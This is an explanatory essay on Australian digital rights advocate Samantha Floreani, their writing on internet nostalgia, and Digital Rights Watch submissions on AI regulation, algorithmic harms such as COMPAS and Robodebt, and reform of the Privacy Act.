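# Samantha Floreani on AI hype, data extraction and surveillance in Australia

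## Samantha Floreani's work and their case for a different internet

Samantha Floreani is an Australian digital rights advocate and writer based in Naarm (Melbourne). Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and free expression, applied to digital technology. From 2020 Floreani worked for Digital Rights Watch, a charity that campaigns on privacy, surveillance and technology policy. In essays, talks and submissions to government, they have criticised exaggerated claims about AI, weak limits on the collection of personal data, and the spread of facial recognition and online age checks. Floreani's 2024 essay "Homesick for Another Internet" sets out the argument behind these positions, which concerns who owns the internet and what it is for.

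### Career

Floreani has worked in privacy, technology education and advocacy. The fullest list of their jobs is in *Samantha Floreani*, an undated profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). They were a senior policy analyst at the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy and freedom of information in the state's public sector, and a privacy and technology specialist at Salinger Privacy, a consultancy. They also sat on the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group. As program director of Code Like a Girl, they developed training for women and non-binary people who wanted to enter the technology industry. They held that job before joining Digital Rights Watch, since *PEEOPLE UPDATES*, a staff page in Digital Rights Watch's 2020 annual report, describes them as a former program director of Code Like a Girl.

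Floreani joined Digital Rights Watch as campaigns officer in May 2020, while studying data science at postgraduate level. By 2023 they were program lead, and spoke in that role at PyCon AU, the Australian conference for Python programmers. In the abstract for the talk, *Digital Rights / Digital Wrongs*, Floreani (2023) complains of "reactive, inconsistent, or technically-incoherent policy" and asks technologists to join the fight. Floreani later became head of policy. Tom Sulston, a co-founder of the charity, now holds that post, and Digital Rights Watch's *our people* page no longer lists Floreani.

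Floreani has since moved into research. *Samantha Floreani*, a profile from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), describes their PhD at Monash University on real estate technology and housing injustice, including how surveillance works in the housing sector and how people experience it. One of their two supervisors, Mark Andrejevic, also sits on the board of Digital Rights Watch. In late 2025, the charity launched a campaign for a legal right to have companies delete personal data (Digital Rights Watch, 2025), but its newer campaigns are not evidence of Floreani's views.

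### Digital Rights Watch and the Privacy Act

Digital Rights Watch was founded in 2016, a year after the federal parliament passed a law that obliges phone and internet companies to keep metadata about their customers for two years. Metadata covers who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. Police and intelligence agencies can consult most of it without a warrant. Tim Singleton Norton, the founding chair, recalled in Digital Rights Watch's annual report (2020) that academics, technology experts and activists met at the offices of ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy, to combine their advocacy against the new law.

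Lizzie O'Shea, the human rights lawyer who succeeded Norton, complained in the same report that Australia is "the only developed country without a bill of rights". Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have human rights statutes, but no national charter lets a person challenge a federal surveillance law as a breach of privacy. Campaigners therefore have to win protections one statute at a time, which is why much of the charity's work is answering government consultations. A department publishes a discussion paper or draft bill, anyone may send a written submission by a set deadline, and the department usually publishes the submissions. Parliamentary committees also take submissions, and call some of the people who made them to give evidence.

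The rest of the charity's work is media comment and public campaigns. It raised privacy concerns about the 2016 census. On 13 April 2017, the deadline for companies to comply with the retention law, it held a day of action and urged Australians to get a VPN, a service that hides a person's browsing from their internet provider. In 2018 it coordinated an alliance against a bill that gave police and security agencies new powers over encrypted messages. Parliament passed the bill that December. Digital Rights Watch is a small organisation. Its undated appeal for donations, *Thank you for taking action*, describes a board and staff who work unpaid, from home and around their regular jobs.

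Much of this work centres on the Privacy Act 1988, Australia's main federal law on how organisations handle personal information. The Act defines this as information about a person who is identified or reasonably identifiable. Its thirteen Australian Privacy Principles allow an organisation to collect only what it reasonably needs for its activities, and require it to tell people why, keep the data secure, and let people see and correct their records. For sensitive information, such as health records and biometric data, an organisation normally needs consent as well. The Act covers federal agencies and businesses with a turnover above A$3 million a year, but exempts registered political parties and most smaller businesses. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), enforces the Act. It investigates complaints, opens its own inquiries, makes determinations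 against organisations, and can ask a federal court to impose penalties. Organisations must also notify it of serious data breaches.

Many of the positions people associate with Floreani appear in Digital Rights Watch's submissions, which are weaker evidence of one person's views than a signed article. Several people may draft a submission. They answer questions set by the government, and the organisation's existing policy determines much of what they say. They also have a reason to ask for what a minister might grant, which can be much less than they want. If Floreani's name is on a submission, Floreani was at least willing to stand behind it as a member of staff. An unsigned submission from the same years is evidence only of Digital Rights Watch's position. In an essay under their own name, Floreani chose the argument and is solely responsible for it, although editors commonly write the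 headline and the summary beneath it.

### Essays and journalism

Samantha Floreani writes about power, social norms and technology, according to their contributor page at the Australian culture magazine Kill Your Darlings. The page lists Guardian Australia and the literary magazines Overland and Meanjin among the places that have published them. The public policy site Pearls and Irritations also has a contributor page for them, from their time as campaigns officer.

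Kill Your Darlings has published two of Floreani's essays. The first, "The New Privacy Paradox", appeared in September 2022. Researchers use "privacy paradox" for the gap between how concerned people say they are about privacy and how readily they give data away. Floreani describes a different paradox, that privacy is a fundamental right, yet powerful people can use it against vulnerable ones. In the second essay, from July 2024, Floreani asks why so many people miss an older internet.

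### "Homesick for Another Internet"

Floreani's *Homesick for Another Internet* begins with a joke about an imaginary commune whose first rule is no internet-connected technology. The commune allows record players, as well as a fridge and a toaster if they aren't connected to each other. Floreani then lists real fashions: flip phones, cassettes, wired headphones, "slow living" videos, and "internetcore", a revival of the clumsy backgrounds and pixel art of early websites.

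Floreani reads these fashions as a wish for a different present. The old designs recall a time when the future of technology still seemed undecided, and people can be drawn to them without believing that life was better in 1998. Floreani draws on the cultural theorist Svetlana Boym's idea that nostalgia can look forward, because fantasies about the past affect what people go on to build. In *Looking for Life Amidst the Dead Internet*, Ashley Good similarly argues that vaporwave, a style of music and art that recycles the commercial imagery of the period, turns nostalgia for the optimism of the 1990s internet into hopeful critique. Both are interpretations, and some people may buy cassettes simply because they like them. Floreani also concedes that trends are cyclical.

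The essay then questions its own premise. "Sentimentality warps accuracy," Floreani writes, and nostalgia hides at least three facts about the old internet. Its privatisation began almost a decade before the turn of the millennium. Its openness helped the companies that later dominated it, because they could place tracking and advertising software across other people's sites. It also had fewer users, who tended to be whiter and richer than today's. The large platforms that people now resent are also places where they make friends, create culture and engage in politics. Much of this history comes from the technology writer Ben Tarnoff. In *Internet for the People*, Tarnoff (2022) argues that the internet is broken because private firms own it and run it for profit, after a long process of privatisation that turned a small research network into a business.

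Floreani uses *You've Got Mail* to show how a culture learns to ignore such criticism. In the 1998 romantic comedy, the owner of a small bookshop falls in love by email with the heir to a chain that is driving her out of business. The only character who distrusts computers is Frank, an eccentric whose interest in the Luddites is treated as a joke. Floreani objects that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, opposed the use of machinery to exploit them, not technology itself. Floreani then uses the bookshop plot to illustrate the history of the internet, with a few large companies in the role of the chain.

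In Floreani's account, surveillance capitalism was the second stage of privatisation. Companies first took over the cables and charged for access, then found a way to make money from what people did online. Surveillance capitalism, a term Shoshana Zuboff made famous in a 2019 book, is a business model that profits from collecting and analysing records of people's behaviour. A company offers a service, often free, and records far more about its users than the service needs. It uses these records to predict what each person will click on or buy, then charges advertisers for the chance to act on the prediction. In *Tying up Goliath*, Kavada (2023) describes the model as the relentless gathering and selling of data on user behaviour, although Google and Meta mostly keep the data and sell access to the audience.

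The last step in Floreani's argument concerns culture. A business that profits from prediction has a reason to serve people more of what they already liked, and Floreani connects this with the theorist Mark Fisher's complaint that capitalist culture recycles itself until nobody can imagine an alternative. Floreani extends the point to AI systems, which learn patterns from existing data. A recruitment tool can repeat past discrimination against women, and a text generator produces prose that is both typical and mediocre. Tools like ChatGPT, they write, "could never do this kind of essential political imagination work". This is the weakest step in the essay. Human writers also learn from what already exists, and training a system on old material does not mean that everything it produces will be old. The recruitment example is much stronger, because past decisions are the standard that the software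 learns to meet.

### How open was the early web?

The historical record supports Floreani's doubts about the golden age, and in places it supports a stronger claim than they make in the essay. CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, put the software in the public domain in April 1993. Two years later the US National Science Foundation retired its backbone network, whose rules had long barred most commercial traffic, and private carriers took over. The free web and the private internet developed in the same few years, so the general public hardly ever had one without the other.

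The claim that openness helped the trackers also holds up technically. A web page can make a reader's browser fetch an image or a piece of code from any other server, so an advertising company can persuade thousands of unrelated sites to include something from its server. When a reader opens a page on one of those sites, the browser contacts the advertiser's server, which stores a cookie, a small file containing an identifying number, on the reader's computer. When the reader visits another of those sites, the advertiser reads the number back, and over time it assembles a history of what that person has read. Netscape introduced cookies in 1994. The web was designed to let pages combine material from different servers, so advertisers could track readers this way without breaking into anything.

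Some of the online places that people miss were businesses much like today's platforms. Floreani mentions GeoCities, which gave people free space for home-made pages, as one of the internets that people loved and lost. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission accused GeoCities of misleading users about what it did with their personal information, including passing it to marketers, and the company settled without admitting a breach. The lovers in *You've Got Mail* meet through AOL, a commercial subscription service that was a walled garden long before Facebook, with its own chat rooms and selection of content.

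The early web also wasn't open to most Australians, because they weren't online. The Australian Bureau of Statistics found that 16% of households had the internet at home in 1998, compared with 64% in 2006–07.

Part of the older internet did disappear, though. In Griffith Review's *Very online feelings* (2025), an anthropologist remembers the mid-2000s, when friends left the chat system IRC for MSN Messenger, and large communities of pseudonymous strangers gave way to private chats among people who already knew each other. The loss was real to those who lived through it. But it happened before social media feeds dominated online life, and because users preferred another product, so surveillance capitalism isn't entirely to blame. Anyone can still put up a strange home-made website, and the biggest change is in where audiences spend their time.

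### Refusal and ownership

Floreani ultimately rejects the commune because personal withdrawal changes nothing for everyone else. They propose a "politics of refusal": to examine what the current economics of technology does to people, "and to decide when to say no". Nostalgia might help start a movement to build something different. The essay doesn't say what that would be or who would do the refusing.

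The gap matters because the two diagnoses lead to different remedies. A strict privacy law could do a great deal if the problem is surveillance, since companies barred from tracking people across the web could still sell advertisements next to relevant articles. But it would leave the same firms in charge, so it wouldn't solve the problem if that problem is private ownership. Tarnoff takes the latter view, wanting publicly and cooperatively owned alternatives to the platforms and rejecting "a more competitive or more rule-bound version of privatization". Floreani borrows Tarnoff's history, but spent their years at Digital Rights Watch pressing for better rules. A person can consistently want both, with regulation as the nearer goal, but the essay doesn't explain how they fit together.

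Public ownership has its own risk, since a government-owned network could bring people's records closer to the police. Australians have reason to notice this because the state passed the data retention law that led to the creation of Digital Rights Watch. Cooperative ownership might avoid the problem, but it would need money and users on a scale that few cooperatives have reached online. Paris (2026) covers the practical side at greater length in *Radical Infrastructure*, which draws on more than eight years of investigation to ask how people could rebuild the internet on fairer terms.

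Floreani is selective about which technologies they refuse. In their doctoral project on surveillance in housing, they also aim to identify technologies that could reduce housing injustice.

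## AI hype, inevitability and the regulation of AI

Floreani's 2024 essay calls for a "politics of refusal" without saying who should refuse. The submissions on AI that they handled for Digital Rights Watch give that role to the government, arguing that it should decide how companies and agencies may use AI and ban some uses.

Floreani is the named contact on three Digital Rights Watch submissions: *Submission to the Digital Technology Taskforce* (2022), *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2023) and *Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the last of which went to a Senate inquiry. Floreani posted the first on the charity's website with a two-sentence introduction (Floreani 2022, *Submission*) and summarised the second in eight points (Floreani 2023, *Submission*). That summary is the closest of these documents to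 a personal statement, although Floreani writes "we" throughout.

### The argument against hype

The 2023 submission responded to a government discussion paper on "safe and responsible AI", published six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Digital Rights Watch began with harms that had already happened. Police in the United States had arrested the wrong people after facial recognition errors, and people had complained that Apple's credit card gave a woman a lower limit than a man with a similar credit rating. Digital Rights Watch argued that governments had "over a decade of case studies" to learn from and didn't need "far-future hypothetical scenarios" to see how AI causes harm.

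Digital Rights Watch next argued that AI hype, "both negative and positive", serves the companies that would profit most from wide adoption under light regulation. A company that promises great benefits gives ministers a reason not to regulate it, and one that warns of extinction makes its product sound immensely powerful while drawing attention away from what the product does now. The charity therefore urged the department to ignore "longtermist hype, fearmongering and speculative fiction". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, and some longtermists worry most about AI causing human extinction.

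Digital Rights Watch added that "there is nothing about AI that is inevitable" and concluded that the government can and should intervene. The organisation repeated the passage almost word for word in 2024.

The claim that AI is inevitable is true of its development overseas but doubtful of its use in Australia. Australia couldn't have stopped American and Chinese companies from developing large language models, and it has little influence over what they build next. But nothing about the technology requires a welfare agency to automate its debt notices or a school to buy a chatbot. In The New Daily's *AI with a little boxing kangaroo sticker* (2026), the political analyst Amy Remeikis makes a similar case against Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's warning that Australia might fall behind on AI. She argues that people look back at the technology that won and call it inevitable, forgetting the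 alternatives it competed with. That is a fair point about history, but it doesn't show that one middle-sized country can choose a different winner.

### COMPAS and Robodebt

All three submissions use COMPAS as a leading example of present harm. COMPAS is commercial software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Digital Rights Watch wrote that it was racially biased, "inaccurately predicting that Black defendants were twice as likely to reoffend" as white ones, though the underlying finding is more specific.

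In 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later criminal records for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk, so the false positive rate was about twice as high for Black defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

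The software's maker replied that a given score meant much the same for either race, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend. Both sides could be right. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 100 people, catching 60% of the reoffenders in each group and being right about 60% of the people it flags. If 50 people in the first group reoffend, the tool flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. If 25 people in the second group reoffend, it flags 25, including 10 of the 75 who don't, a rate of 13%. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise the share of reoffenders caught, the share of flags that are right and the false positive rate. Choosing which of these measures matters is a moral and political decision. The reoffending rates are also suspect, since they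 come from arrests and charges, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

Digital Rights Watch also wrote that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal justice experience. This is a good summary of a 2018 study by the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who showed short descriptions of 1,000 of the Broward County defendants to people recruited online. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority verdict was correct 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The recruits were not told anyone's race, but they wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of white ones. The figures for COMPAS were 40% and 25%. The study undermines the case for buying the software, but it also suggests that much of the disparity would remain without it.

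Robodebt is the stronger example. From 2015 to 2019 Australia's federal government used an automated scheme to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, the scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight they were unemployed, and demand money back. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

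In 2022 Digital Rights Watch cited Robodebt to show what happens when governments automate decisions without rules, risk assessments and safeguards. By 2024 it wanted preventing another such scheme to be "a key objective of regulation of AI". But Robodebt wasn't AI in any ordinary sense. Its flaw was a simple division, so a law limited to machine learning would have missed it. The charity eventually addressed this in October 2024 by asking the government for a definition that included simpler automated systems. O'Shea, not Floreani, was the contact for that submission.

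### The existential-risk dispute

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Two public appeals had put it in the news shortly before the 2023 submission. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In May, a one-sentence statement called for treating the reduction of extinction risk from AI as "a global priority". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes both appeals.

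The case for suspicion often starts with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who signed the May statement at around the time he suggested that European regulation might drive his company out of Europe. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* discusses this coincidence. The European rules dealt with copyright, privacy and police use of AI, all present concerns. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues more broadly that the people who speak most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna develop the argument at book length in *The AI Con*. Wilson (2025) reviews the book sympathetically in *What are we talking about when we talk about AI?*, although he runs an Australian laboratory that builds AI for law enforcement and calls the field's technical progress remarkable.

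Digital Rights Watch offered thin evidence for its own version. The passage relies on two opinion articles, and the charity attributed one of them to The Washington Post when it had appeared in The Washington Spectator, a much smaller publication. The charity repeated the mistake in 2024.

A harder problem with the reasoning is that a company can profit from a warning that is true. Many people who signed the 2023 statement had no company to promote, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The March letter also asked for a halt, which someone seeking light regulation would be unlikely to do, and Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that governments should license powerful models. Floreani anticipates this in the summary by warning of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself,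 and licensing could keep out smaller rivals. But if opposing regulation and requesting it both count as proof of self-interest, we can't use a company's conduct to judge whether its warning is sound.

A weaker version of the premise is defensible. Parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so a debate about extinction could take time and staff away from work on welfare algorithms even if the extinction risk is real. But in survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Public concern is only a rough guide to how officials spend their time. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a major speech, and the following year the EU still adopted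 a law that covers hiring software, credit scoring and police surveillance. An article in Noema describes extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely but accepts that the debate may draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general.

Some critics on the left object to the attack on hype for a different reason. They argue that exposing a product as worse than advertised implies that a better one would be acceptable. But whether or not AI works well, its main effect may be to move power from workers and citizens to employers, platforms and the state. Robodebt produced wrong answers for years and still gave the government power over people who couldn't prove what they had earned long before. The objection has more force against the marketing critique in *The AI Con* than against Floreani, who also warned that the AI boom was "consolidating power in a handful of companies". Better testing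 addresses exaggerated claims but not the concentration of power, which can happen even faster when a system works perfectly.

### What the submissions asked for

The requests grew between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 submission responded to an issues paper on making Australia a leader in digital regulation. Digital Rights Watch thought the paper was too concerned with removing barriers to business, and criticised its suggestion that a machine can only reflect the inputs its users provide, which overlooks the bias already in historical records.

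Digital Rights Watch proposed three rights for people affected by automated decision-making, meaning decisions made wholly or partly by software. People could object and opt out, have a decision reviewed, and receive a plain-language explanation of how the system worked or reached its result. In 2022 these rights applied only to government agencies. Digital Rights Watch also wanted an algorithmic impact assessment, an audit and an evaluation whenever an organisation proposed to use AI in a high-risk area. An area's risk would depend on factors such as the sector, the scale of the decisions and the use of sensitive information. It asked for a federal right to privacy, but not yet for an AI law or a Human Rights Act.

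The following year Digital Rights Watch asked for both, and no longer limited the three rights to government agencies. The AI law would follow the approach of the EU's AI Act, which was still in draft. The EU law sorts systems by risk, bans a few practices such as social scoring, and places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. Digital Rights Watch wanted Australia to have a similar category of banned uses, including some facial recognition, and stronger privacy law to control the data that AI systems use. A federal Human Rights Act would let people challenge unjust uses of AI, and a separate charter would set out how rights apply to digital technology.

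Digital Rights Watch's most useful criticism of the government's plan was that its table for ranking AI risks mixed up the dangers of a technology with the dangers of a particular use. The charity compared AI with motor vehicles, for which governments set safety standards and separately limit speed and forbid drunk or underage driving. By the same logic, a regulator could require a model to pass security tests before release, then restrict what a police force does with it. The comparison is less helpful on how to write the standards. Engineers know what a car is for and can crash-test it, but developers sell the same language model for writing emails and advising patients, and its behaviour can change when someone connects it to new tools. The charity recognised part of this difficulty and asked for risk assessments to continue after deployment.

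The submission criticised voluntary rules. It called Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles "functionally ineffective" because they didn't tell organisations what to do and nobody enforced them. It also cited research that codes of ethics barely affect how engineers work. Floreani summarised the position as "We don't trust AI companies to self-regulate." The submission acknowledged that voluntary schemes can help companies that want to prove themselves trustworthy.

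Robodebt is a good test of the proposed rights. An honest explanation would have exposed the income averaging at once, but a right of appeal would have done less because people already had one. In 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged income didn't prove a debt, and the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. In 2024 Digital Rights Watch went beyond individual rights and asked for a dedicated regulator with the power to demand information, order a company to retrain a system, and restrict its use. Such a regulator would address the failure in Robodebt more directly than the 2022 requests, because it could stop a scheme for everyone. Digital Rights Watch also criticised the final EU law for letting companies judge the risk of some products themselves and for exempting national security.

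### The mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. These organisations would have to manage risks, test systems before and after release, keep records, allow for human oversight, and give people a way to challenge decisions. The guardrails would also have covered the most capable general-purpose models. The government offered three ways to make the guardrails law: amend existing statutes one by one, pass a framework law that other statutes could draw on, or pass a single AI Act. On the same day it issued a voluntary standard with nearly identical content.

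The third option was close to what Floreani had sought in submissions. Digital Rights Watch's October response, which again listed O'Shea as the contact, is in an appendix to its *Submission to the Treasury* (2024). The charity supported an AI Act, described the first option as "at risk of being functionally equivalent to inaction", and criticised the proposal for lacking outright bans and a plan for enforcement. In November the Senate committee that had received Floreani's submission recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk AI across the economy.

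The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the main opposing case. In an interim report in August 2025, it estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had reviewed the gaps in existing law. The commission reasoned that consumer, privacy and discrimination laws already apply to companies that use AI, so new AI-specific rules should be a last resort. Business groups added that separate Australian rules could deter investment and lead companies to withhold products from a small market.

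The A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI might contribute, not of what the guardrails would cost, so it doesn't show whether they are worth having. The legal argument is stronger, because Robodebt was unlawful without any AI statute and a careful review might find that many other harms are too. Digital Rights Watch had already responded to this argument in 2024, conceding that existing laws cover many AI harms but calling it unrealistic to rely on people to sue over harms they may not know about. As for the worry about investment, the 2023 submission had asked for rules consistent with those overseas, so that multinational companies wouldn't face another set of conflicting duties. Europe has since become a less steady model, as the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

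While the government deliberated, only the voluntary standard applied. In *The Fight for Digital Rights in the Age of AI*, Gledhill-Tucker (2025) complained on behalf of Digital Rights Watch that companies were left with voluntary guardrails when the technology industry showed little interest in obeying even binding laws. The government then set aside mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025, choosing to rely on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute that would test systems and advise on risks.

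In July 2026 Albanese announced an office of AI within his department and a legal obligation for large new data centres to underwrite new power supply. In The New Daily, Remeikis objected that Albanese had no plan to stop AI from replacing workers, and doubted that the energy obligation would have much effect. Neither measure gives people the right to refuse, question or appeal an automated decision.

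## Data extraction, consent and reform of the Privacy Act

Digital Rights Watch's 2023 submission on AI, for which Floreani was the contact, also objected to data extractivism, meaning the harvesting of people's data while giving them no say in how others use it. The charity argued that the biggest technology companies entered the AI boom with an advantage, because they had collected personal information for years under light regulation and taught people to expect this collection. It said that "by regulating the data, we regulate the fuel", though it conceded that privacy law couldn't fix every problem with AI.

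The metaphor fits some kinds of AI better than others. Credit scores and recommendation feeds run on records of behaviour, so a company that has tracked people for a decade has an obvious advantage. Language models learn largely from text that anyone can copy from the web. OpenAI owned no social network or search engine when it built GPT-3, and it released ChatGPT first despite the records that Google and Meta held. For language models, the older habit that mattered was treating anything public as free to take.

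Digital Rights Watch's best example is Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring of letting staff watch customers' private videos and of training algorithms on customers' footage without consent. The submission states that the commission "ruled" against Ring, but the two sides had agreed on a settlement. The settlement required Ring to delete the videos and also the models and algorithms derived from them, which Ring could have kept if it had only been fined.

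### How personal data reaches a model

Secondary use means using information for a purpose other than the one an organisation collected it for. A gym might record members' attendance to manage crowding, then use the records to train software that predicts who will cancel. The Privacy Act allows this if members consent, or if they would reasonably expect it and the new purpose is related to the old one. Data brokers gather records from many sources, combine them and sell the result, so a buyer may not know what people originally agreed to. Digital Rights Watch wanted tighter limits on secondary use and data brokering, and suggested making AI providers declare the sources of their training data.

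Software can also produce personal information that nobody supplied. In a 2013 study of 58,000 Facebook users, researchers at Cambridge and Microsoft used "likes" to predict private traits. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model told them apart 88% of the time. Australia's privacy regulator calls this "collection via creation" and treats it like any other collection, so a company normally needs the same consent to infer someone's sexuality as it would to collect that information by asking. But this is guidance, and Digital Rights Watch wanted it written into the Act. Floreani called the change "critical" in Information Age's *Privacy Act proof will be in the pudding*, which also reports Facebook's argument that inferred data belongs to the company that creates it. Floreani said it would be "good" if the reform hurt Facebook.

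The submission overstates how much privacy reform would help with proxy variables, which are facts that stand in for a protected characteristic. If a lender removes race from its records but keeps postcodes, and ethnic groups tend to live in different suburbs, a model can use suburb as a substitute for race. Better privacy law would have limited effect here, since lenders have good reasons to hold addresses, and discrimination law addresses the harm more directly. Auditors may also need applicants' race to detect the problem, but a strict rule against unnecessary collection would discourage lenders from recording it.

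The submission also wrongly attributes leaks of training data to overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. A model can do well on new material and still memorise particular examples. The paper that Digital Rights Watch cites, by Samuel Yeom and colleagues, found that overfitting is sufficient for some privacy attacks but not necessary. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some with names and contact details, even though the model predicted unseen text almost as well as its training text. *Generative AI and data protection* also treats memorisation as an established risk of language models. A model could therefore pass a test for overfitting and still reveal someone's phone number.

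### Consent and the 2023 review

In their signed articles on privacy reform, Floreani never mentions generative AI but argues that privacy protection should not depend on consent. "Consent doesn't override your right to privacy," Floreani (2022) wrote in *Cheat sheet*, after data breaches at the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank exposed the records of millions of people. They argued that nobody asks visitors to consent to a dangerous building, because people expect rules that make buildings safe, and that companies should likewise have to handle data fairly whether or not people click "agree". In *How to write a submission to the Privacy Act Review*, Floreani (2023) called it "unrealistic" to make individuals responsible for protecting themselves when they can hardly take part in the economy without handing over data.

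*Privacy reform is important* (2022), a third post under Floreani's name, criticises "the data extractivist business model". Floreani adapted the post from a speech by O'Shea, so the phrase is better evidence of O'Shea's thinking than of Floreani's.

The Attorney-General's Department published its review of the Privacy Act in February 2023, with 116 proposals. One would require any collection, use or disclosure of personal information to be "fair and reasonable". Floreani (2023), in *Media Release*, welcomed a proposed statutory tort that would let people sue over a serious invasion of privacy, even by someone the Act doesn't cover. Floreani also welcomed a direct right of action, which would let people sue an organisation for breaching the Act instead of relying on the regulator, as well as a right to erasure and a right to object to the use of one's data. Floreani told Crikey that the review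 was "bolder than I expected it to be".

But many of the ideas had been around for almost a decade, and Floreani hoped the Labor government would "stand their ground against tech and business lobbyists". The Human Rights Law Centre, a legal advocacy group, made much the same appeal in *Stronger laws needed to protect privacy and prevent data harvesting*.

Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to the Attorney-General’s Department on the 2022 Report* (2023), with Floreani again as contact, was more critical. It identified a loophole in the fairness test, which would consider whether an organisation reasonably needed the data for its functions. A data broker's function is to trade data, so the broker could argue that almost anything it did was necessary. Digital Rights Watch wanted the law to state that necessity alone doesn't make a practice fair. It also wanted the test to bind police and called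 for a complete ban on trading personal information.

The charity's least familiar request was for minimum payments to victims of data breaches. Someone caught in several breaches is worse off than someone caught in one, but may be unable to prove which company caused which harm. It pointed to California, where people can claim US$100 to US$750 per breach without proving a larger loss.

### What has become law

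The Attorney-General's Department published its *Government response to the Privacy Act Review Report* in September 2023. The government agreed to 38 proposals, agreed in principle to 68 and merely noted ten. It declined to endorse an unqualified right to opt out of targeted advertising, as the law firm Mallesons pointed out in *Inching forwards*.

Parliament passed the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act in November 2024. Ford lists the Act's main contents in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*: the statutory tort, stronger enforcement powers for the regulator, a children's online privacy code and a duty to be open about automated decisions. In August 2026 the government released a second set of draft changes, the Attorney-General’s Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026*.

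| Proposal in the 2023 review | 2024 Act | 2026 draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory tort | In force since 10 June 2025 | Already law |
| Direct right of action | Absent | Absent |
| Right to erasure | Absent | Large digital platforms only |
| Right to object | Absent | Only an opt-out from direct marketing |
| Fair and reasonable test | Absent | Included, with exceptions |
| Inference as collection | Absent | Included |

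People who sue under the tort don't have to prove that they suffered damage, according to Mallesons' *New avenues, new exposures*, but they do have to show that the invasion was intentional or reckless. A company whose poor security lets in a hacker may therefore escape liability. Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that the duty to disclose automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026, which is also the regulator's deadline for registering the children's code. When the government introduced the 2024 legislation, Electronic Frontiers Australia called it disappointing, partly because it didn't change the definition of consent.

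The draft bill gives Digital Rights Watch much of what it sought in 2023. It would cover people a company can single out without knowing their names, and treat deriving information as collecting it. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* consultation paper gives the example of a business that takes an order for a halal meal. The order isn't sensitive information in itself, but the business would need consent if it later used the order to infer the customer's religion for marketing.

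On other points the draft falls short of those requests. Companies could still trade personal information with consent, and consent could still be implied. Police could collect what they reasonably believe they need without passing the fairness test, and most small businesses would stay exempt from the Act. The draft narrows the loophole for data brokers but does not close it. The fairness test would consider whether a practice "relates to" an organisation's functions, a looser standard than necessity, but no single factor would decide the result.

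Floreani's warning about lobbyists fits this record, although lobbying may not have caused the omissions. Ministers had their own reasons to hesitate, such as the cost to small businesses. The department accepted comments until 18 September 2026, and its *Privacy Reform* web page described the bill as "subject to further consideration by government".

### A public photo in a training set

Human Rights Watch reported in *Australia* (2024) that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train AI tools, included personal photos of Australian children without the knowledge or consent of the children or their families. The dataset contains links to 5.85 billion captioned images. Human Rights Watch checked a tiny fraction of them and found 190 photos of Australian children.

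In 2012 a mother posts a public photo of her daughter at a religious school, with a caption naming them both. The mother has accepted the website's terms and is happy for strangers to see the picture, but her daughter hasn't consented. The draft bill would require consent to be informed, current and specific, and a choice made in 2012 couldn't have been specific about image generators that didn't yet exist.

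Nine years later someone adds the photo to a dataset and an AI developer downloads it, both without asking permission. The regulator, the OAIC, already warns developers in its *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models* that public data isn't automatically lawful to train on. The draft would add the fairness test, with the child's best interests as a primary consideration. If the caption reveals the girl's religion, the current Act normally requires consent to collect that information. But the draft would drop this requirement for publicly available documents, which the department says may include social media posts.

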